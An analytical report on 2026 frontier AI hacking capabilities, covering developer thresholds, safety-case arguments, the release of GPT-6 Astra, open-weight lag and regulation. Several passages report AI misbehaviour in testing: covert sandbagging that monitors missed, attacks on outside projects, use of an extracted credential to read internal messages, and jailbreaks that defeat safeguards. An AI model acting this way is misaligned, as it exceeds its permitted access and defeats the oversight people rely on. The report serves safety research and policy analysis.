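| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Protection against misuse before release, and security against theft of the model |
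| OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what they must achieve |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Security against theft, and a reasoned case that the remaining risk of an external release is acceptable |
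| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | n/a |

OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm that would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. Extra harm is closer to what people care about, but it depends on attackers and targets, so no test of the model can measure it directly. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the main one, the company may move the alert threshold.

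Anthropic can still restrict a model because of its hacking ability, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. But outsiders have no written cyber threshold to judge that decision against.

### Words that leave room for judgement

Assessments of a model's capability depend heavily on what counts as a "hardened" target. Irregular observed no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts concluded that it had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts running a test can also misjudge whether a target is hardened. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release.

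The term "critical" systems is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI's framework justifies the threshold by citing the danger to military and industrial systems, but the published expert tests used a browser and an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Many important systems run on such software, so the tests are reasonable but indirect evidence of that danger. The framework also doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

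"Without human intervention" could mean several things. In OpenAI's tests, people chose the targets, supplied the source code and tools, and asked Astra to try again on the official browser. They were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. A strict reader could call the request to try again an intervention. In its announcement, OpenAI described the ability as working "without a person guiding each step", a looser standard than the one in its framework.

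The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also points out that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work, while OpenAI's wording for High emphasises automation. But a precise threshold can quickly become useless. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score of 90% on one benchmark, a model that had memorised the answers would have crossed it, and a dangerous model with different strengths might not have. Developers therefore have to use some judgement, so it matters who makes the decision and whether others can check it.

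### The inability argument

The simplest argument for releasing a model is the *inability argument*, which holds that the model is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make this argument for hacking. It uses a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft makers already use safety cases.

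The developer starts with specific ways the model could cause harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the model might enable a technical person with no security training to match an apprentice security specialist at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues advise choosing the easiest harmful cases, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

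The developer then picks tasks that stand in for each case, such as capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. It has to explain why a model that fails these tasks would also fail in a real attack. Finally, it tests the model, sometimes with human users, and shows that the model does not raise the attacker to the next level of skill.

The template also lists *defeaters*, ways a step could be wrong. For example, the exercises might not resemble real attacks, or the testers might have elicited the model's abilities poorly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap for new kinds of attack, since nobody can test for a method that hasn't been thought of. They propose watching for such attacks after release and revising the safety case if any appear. This plan is weak support for a decision about OpenAI's Critical threshold, half of which concerns these attacks. It is weaker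 still for an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw.

Even for familiar attacks, a run of failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 12 independent runs and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

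1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

A model that never succeeded in the test could still succeed in more than one in five attempts. An attacker who made ten attempts would then very likely get in.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 92% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

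Developers can afford more runs. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of Zero Energy was $168, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $50,000. But they would reduce uncertainty only for that network, with that scaffold and token budget. It is therefore much easier to reduce the statistical uncertainty than to close the gap between the test and a real attack.

Developers who rely on this argument also run out of usable tests as models improve. According to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first one it treated as High. By the time it tested Astra, it had retired the capture-the-flag test because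 models were solving nearly everything. A model that passes an easy test isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer cite failure on that test as evidence that it is safe.

Future inability arguments are also harder to make because a model may deliberately do badly on tests, or "sandbag". OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on some tests and hide it, and monitors that read its written reasoning missed most or all of the cases. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it sandbagged covertly. There is no sign that Astra did this in its hacking tests, where it scored very high. But a low score from a later model of this kind would be weaker evidence of inability than a low score from GPT-5 was.

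### From "cannot" to "is prevented"

Once a model succeeds on tests for a dangerous capability, a developer that wants to release it has to argue that something prevents the harm. The developer can argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, which Goemans and colleagues call a *control* argument, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause harm, which they call a *trustworthiness* argument.

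OpenAI's framework calls for protection against both malicious users and a model that acts harmfully on its own. A developer can guard against malicious users through refusals that jailbreaks don't defeat, monitoring that catches misuse in time, or giving access only to people it trusts. It can guard against harmful actions by the model through training, oversight and limits on what the model can access.

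These claims are harder to support than claims of inability because they depend on filters, staff and customers as well as the model, and they have to stay true after release while attackers look for ways around the safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many forbidden requests) against the best-defended systems.

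Several layers of protection help most if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests independently, 0.1% get through. If the same trick defeats all three layers, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. A developer therefore needs to test the layers together as well as one at a time.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. SiliconANGLE pointed out in *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI did not specify which of the two Critical conditions was in doubt.

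It makes sense to add protections to a model that might be dangerous, because unnecessary protection costs far less than releasing a dangerous model without it. If, hypothetically, extra protection cost $1 billion and releasing a dangerous model without it cost society $50 billion on average, the protection would be worth paying for whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeded 2%. With any similar ratio, protection is justified well before a developer has proof of danger.

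OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, strengthened the encryption of its parameters and monitored all its work with tools. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It had already been tightening security since the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, and had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The run restarted on 28 August.

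OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is debatable whether this satisfied its own rule to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also said in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way. A defender could reply that OpenAI set new requirements quickly and paused whatever didn't meet them, but the rule allows this reading only because OpenAI itself decides when it has specified enough safeguards.

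On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The strongest evidence came from the expert tests, in which Astra could use web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Besides breaking into the browser, in less than 12 hours it found new flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the perfect ExploitBench score more cautiously, because in one of those tasks Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead broke in with a different published flaw that it remembered.

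OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had designed the safeguards with three disasters in mind: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, an attack on industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in losses. If Astra doesn't refuse a dangerous request, detectors that monitor its internal activity can pause the answer while another model checks it. OpenAI can also ban accounts it suspects of misuse.

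Four outside companies tried to jailbreak the protected model and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' rules, but their success still suggests that other jailbreaks remain undiscovered.

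The evidence about Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently elsewhere. As with zero successful attacks, zero bad actions in one test doesn't rule out a very different result in another.

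OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions for its customers, but the monitor runs while the agent is working and may react only after the damage is done. For some kinds of requests from software, the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the work.

### Two levels of access

OpenAI released Astra in stages. At launch, ordinary users could use it to review and fix code, but it refused almost all requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit. Only a small group of testers could at first use it for more advanced defensive work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted users through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which requires stronger account security.

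| Task, with GPT-6 Astra | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The same model is therefore almost useless for these tasks with one kind of account and very useful with another. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit, and even with this access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

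Vetting keeps most criminals out, but it makes each approved account more valuable to steal. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of having their account stolen in a given year, there is a 99% chance that at least one account will be stolen that year. OpenAI plans for stolen accounts, and vetted users are still subject to monitoring.

In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations, so the main protection was the choice of customers. The company later released its strongest model as two products, which it described as the same underlying model in its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

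This is close to OpenAI's arrangement. The April release didn't need safeguards that could withstand the whole public, but it left most defenders without the model. Fable reaches far more people and relies on its safeguards to keep ordinary users from accessing the model's full ability. The wider release is therefore no evidence that the underlying model is less dangerous than Mythos Preview was.

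Anthropic was thus more restrictive in April than OpenAI was in September, although OpenAI's model had crossed a written threshold for hacking and Anthropic's current policy has no hacking threshold. A threshold doesn't determine how cautious a company will be. Its main benefit is that outsiders can compare what the company did with what it promised.

### Who judges the developer?

Developers write these thresholds, interpret the evidence and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, make the final decision on risk reports and the releases that depend on them.

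Developers can also change the rules they set for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It revised the new policy four times by 8 July.

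Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a model that can automate AI research. The argument is sound but limited, because every company can make it about the others. Google DeepMind may count weak safeguards on a rival's equally capable model as a reason its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements in response to a rival only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision. Of these rules, OpenAI's is the best at preventing a slide towards the weakest safeguards, provided that the company can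 measure a rival's safeguards accurately.

Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that only developers have full access to the model, the staff who built it and the unfinished versions. OpenAI also let outsiders test Astra and gave the model its most severe rating, which led to expensive delays. This is evidence that a company can apply its own rules against its short-term interest. But OpenAI announced the final rating only two days before release, which left outsiders little time to challenge the decision. Anthropic, itself a developer, argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

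### Does alarm serve publicity?

A company that calls its model too dangerous for general use also tells customers and investors that the model is very powerful, which can help sell the restricted product. When OpenAI released Astra, it committed $1 billion to subsidising Daybreak for defenders, many of whom may become paying customers.

A warning issued for publicity can still be true, so it is more useful to ask whether the evidence supports it. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved more than twice as many challenges on real products as its predecessor, and AISI later watched it take over Zero Energy. A desire for publicity also does not explain well why the company held back its largest training run. It may have more influence on what a company emphasises. Gooding notes that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than its predecessor but left out unfavourable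 findings by outside testers, which appeared in the much longer system card.

### What do the limits cost defenders?

Defenders often need a working exploit to tell whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Standard access to Astra almost never provides one, and attackers won't wait for approval before using another model. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

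Even accurate safeguards may mostly interrupt innocent people. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it stops are legitimate.

Vetted access helps a security company with staff who can apply for it more than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in their spare time. OpenAI's subsidy is meant to reach some of these volunteers, along with utilities, local governments and community banks, but at first it gives priority to organisations in the United States. A delay does the least harm if defenders use it to fix flaws before the wider release. Defenders who can't get access during the delay lose the benefit of the early warning.

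### Use inside the company

A release decision comes too late for some dangers, because a company's own staff and software use a model for weeks or months beforehand. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. After the incident, OpenAI added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against cyber misuse only for external release, arguing that background checks and access restrictions already deal with malicious employees. Its separate assessment of the danger from a misaligned model does cover high-risk internal use.

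Better behaviour doesn't remove the need for such checks. Gooding reports that when OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read the company's internal messages. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that gave it 10,000 such tasks a day would expect about six flags a day.

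## How long does restricting access keep a capability out of attackers' hands?

OpenAI could add protections to GPT-6 Astra when its testers found new jailbreaks, and it can still ban a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these options when it publishes the parameters. Restricting a closed model therefore delays attackers only until somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same work, which usually took between four and seven months in 2026.

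### Releases that nobody can undo

No company monitors someone who runs an open-weight model privately, and that person can often train away the model's refusals. Many attackers wouldn't need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused only a few tasks and that AISI got past these refusals by trying again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai and found that simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models, although the team works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

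A test before release also can't show how good a model will become after more training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in a government test. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which it announced two months after GLM-5.2, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Few criminals could match Z.ai's training budget, but a state could, and it would have no reason to disclose the improved model.

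### AISI's comparison

AISI measured the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding which older closed model each new open-weight model performed about as well as. It gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to some that need a decade of experience, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches on a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens.

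The open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI puts less weight on this comparison because it has far fewer ranges like this one than short tasks.

The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured 6 to 10 months.

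The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI warned that the figure might not hold. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump in spring 2026, so its result couldn't show how long it would take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of hacking ability, which was good reason to expect a longer wait.

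### Kimi K3

The first important test after that warning was of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before Moonshot published its parameters. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
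|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target program | n/a | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, full takeovers | n/a | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The ExploitBench scores understate the gap between the models. The two institutes gave models credit for milestones such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever running code of its own choosing, which an attacker usually needs to do.

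The range results give two different lags. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, a February model, which implies a lag of five months. But the first full takeover by any model came in April and Kimi K3's came in July, a lag of three months. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs and could easily have failed in all of them, so the five-month figure is more reliable.

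Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall rating of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer would get from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Later measurements

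Other estimates from 2026 mostly agree. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) independently matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on hacking. CAISI judged the model's general ability closer to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, so the lag was shorter for hacking than for AI overall. Lyptus Research's study of time horizons put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's index to GLM-5.3.

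AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* on 8 December 2026. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

| Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
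| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months |

The new ranges are better defended than The Last Ones. One has real-time antivirus software on every machine and signed network traffic. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over that range in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That difference is too small to be meaningful. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused no tasks.

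*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to prevent this by removing hacking data before it released the model's parameters. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's online service, and the downloadable version may differ. If it doesn't, AISI's result supports the argument that hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming skill.

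Neither model completed Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra takes over reliably. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of that standard would appear between January and April 2027. Past lags are a shaky basis for this extrapolation. *How far behind are open models?* explains that a measured lag describes how long an earlier ability stayed closed, and today's abilities may stay closed for a longer or shorter time. It also notes that testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a given score early by luck and makes the lag look longer than it is.

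Some attackers don't have to wait at all, because they get into closed models through stolen accounts and illegal resellers.

### What a head start is worth

Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users are protected from a flaw only after the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix.

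Software makers have been slow to fix AI-found flaws so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. If makers produced all 217 fixes in the seven months from April to November, they fixed 31 flaws a month, and fixing the rest at that rate would take 13 years. The real position is probably better, because many of the reports may be recent, some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and makers presumably deal with the worst flaws first. Even so, more early access for people who look for flaws would mainly add to the backlog of unfixed ones.

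The value of the lag depends on how it compares with the time a repair takes. Suppose defenders find a flaw one month after they get early access, the maker needs four more months to check the report and release a fix, and users need another two to install it. Suppose also that attackers find the flaw as soon as they have a comparable open-weight model.

| Event | 4-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|
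| Defenders find the flaw | Month 1 | Month 1 |
| Attackers get a comparable model | Month 4 | Month 10 |
| The maker releases a fix | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Users have installed the fix | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| Time during which attackers can use the flaw | 3 months | None |

If the whole repair takes R months and the lag is L months, users are exposed for R − L months, or not at all if L is larger. Shortening the repair by a month therefore reduces exposure as much as lengthening the lag by a month, and defenders have far more control over the repair. A maker that needed one month instead of four would eliminate the exposure, even with the short lag. For a factory controller that its owner will replace in ten years, neither lag makes much difference.

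In one respect, the table makes the longer lag look better than it is, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well GLM-5.3 could use this information. Mozilla publishes fixes to its Firefox browser in open code before the update reaches users. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and access to only what was public when each Firefox version came out.

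GLM-5.3 exploited all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read a file from any visitor's computer. A successful attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

This was harder than copying an answer from the fix. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preparation. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome but failed to break into it.

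So in the example, attackers with an existing open-weight model might use the flaw between month 5 and month 7, however long the lag is. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them. Mozilla and Google already update their browsers every week, which is quick for software, but the attacks in this experiment were faster.

### The dispute over open weights

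Z.ai argues against restricting access to advanced defensive tools. It wants them to reach open-source developers and small security teams, and says a handful of closed-model companies shouldn't control them, Baptista and Chen report. Its own trials with Chinese universities and security firms found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after a breach, when US models declined to help.

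Open-weight models also have advantages outside emergencies. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone else, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. Some safety research, including some at AISI, needs access to a model's parameters.

Countries without a leading AI company have a further reason to want open-weight models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that dependent countries should use open-weight models as a hedge. They add that this hedge carries political risk. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so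 a country that relies on them has swapped one foreign supplier for another, although nobody can take back a copy the country has already downloaded.

The case against releasing open-weight models comes partly from companies that sell closed ones. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, three days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models.

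Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* doesn't depend on a frontier model. He writes that criminal groups mostly aren't held back by any single task, and that a moderately capable agent they can run privately, with no company watching, could speed up many parts of their work at once. This is a fair challenge to Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks, and it fits the NCSC's finding that attackers use cheap open-weight models against old weaknesses.

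The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks warnings about Mythos went too far. In April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert (2026) replies in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had since reached that level. When he first made this argument, its parameters had been public for over a month, and little seemed to him to have changed. He thinks an accidental release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden break. By the end of October, after a run of critical flaws in popular software, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it".

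Lambert's evidence is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 probably hadn't caught up with Mythos. Although it beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Barry estimates that its overall hacking ability matched that of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. It completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, and Moonshot published that model's parameters only after Lambert wrote. Attackers have also been slow to adopt new tools, so a quiet month or two is weak evidence. Lambert is right that the predicted disaster hadn't happened, but the test he proposes began only recently.

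Both sides also have to consider how much one developer can achieve by withholding a model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected partners tested it, which is long enough to find some flaws but not to fix many. If Z.ai had never released the parameters, attackers would have had Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later. In the worked example, a ten-week delay would cut three months of exposure to about three weeks, a large benefit for a short delay. But defenders who rely on open-weight models would also have gone without GLM-5.3 during those ten weeks.

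## What do laws require, and what could rules do under this uncertainty?

Developers made most of the release decisions in 2026 themselves, but governments now have some say. Before any model could hack well, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described three problems that governments face in regulating the most capable models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and a developer may not notice them. Once a model is in use, it is hard to stop people from doing harm with it. Models also spread through open release, theft or imitation. In 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

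Unexpected capabilities are the worst of these for lawmakers because they undermine any rule that depends on a test result. Suppose a law requires strong safeguards for every model that passes a certain hacking test. A model that fails the test can be sold without those safeguards. Six months later, a customer writes a better scaffold that lets the model do what the law was supposed to guard against, although nobody has broken the law. If the developer has published the model's parameters, regulators cannot recall it.

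Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for development, release and the period after release. They proposed safety standards, ways to enforce them, and ways for regulators to see what developers are doing. A related paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), adds that the risks are inherently hard to assess and that developers don't follow best practice in managing them. A law can improve how companies manage risk even if nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

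### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Timing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | Test for and reduce large-scale risks, including cyber offence | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal or recall |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
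| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's, with faster incident reports | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order 14409 | The National Security Agency designates a model | None; developers may offer early access | Since June 2026 | None |
| UK testing by AISI | Agreement with the developer | None | Before or after release | None |

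The EU has the strongest law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack.

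The Act leaves the details of testing to a code of practice, which companies can sign as one way of complying. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares it with tiers it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds protection and repeats the process. It must do this before it puts the model on the market, and it must consider cyber offence every time, however capable it thinks its model is at hacking.

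The code deals with uncertainty more directly than most rules do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, so they can't simply test with a small token budget. Samwald and colleagues also require lighter tests at "trigger points" during the model's life, which a company can define by training compute, user access or inference compute, among other things. A company must also estimate when it will build a model in a higher tier than any it has so far, the kind of forecast that proved too slow in 2026. It has to state its assumptions, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

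Each company still chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, but it must show its full framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can now act if the framework is inadequate. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

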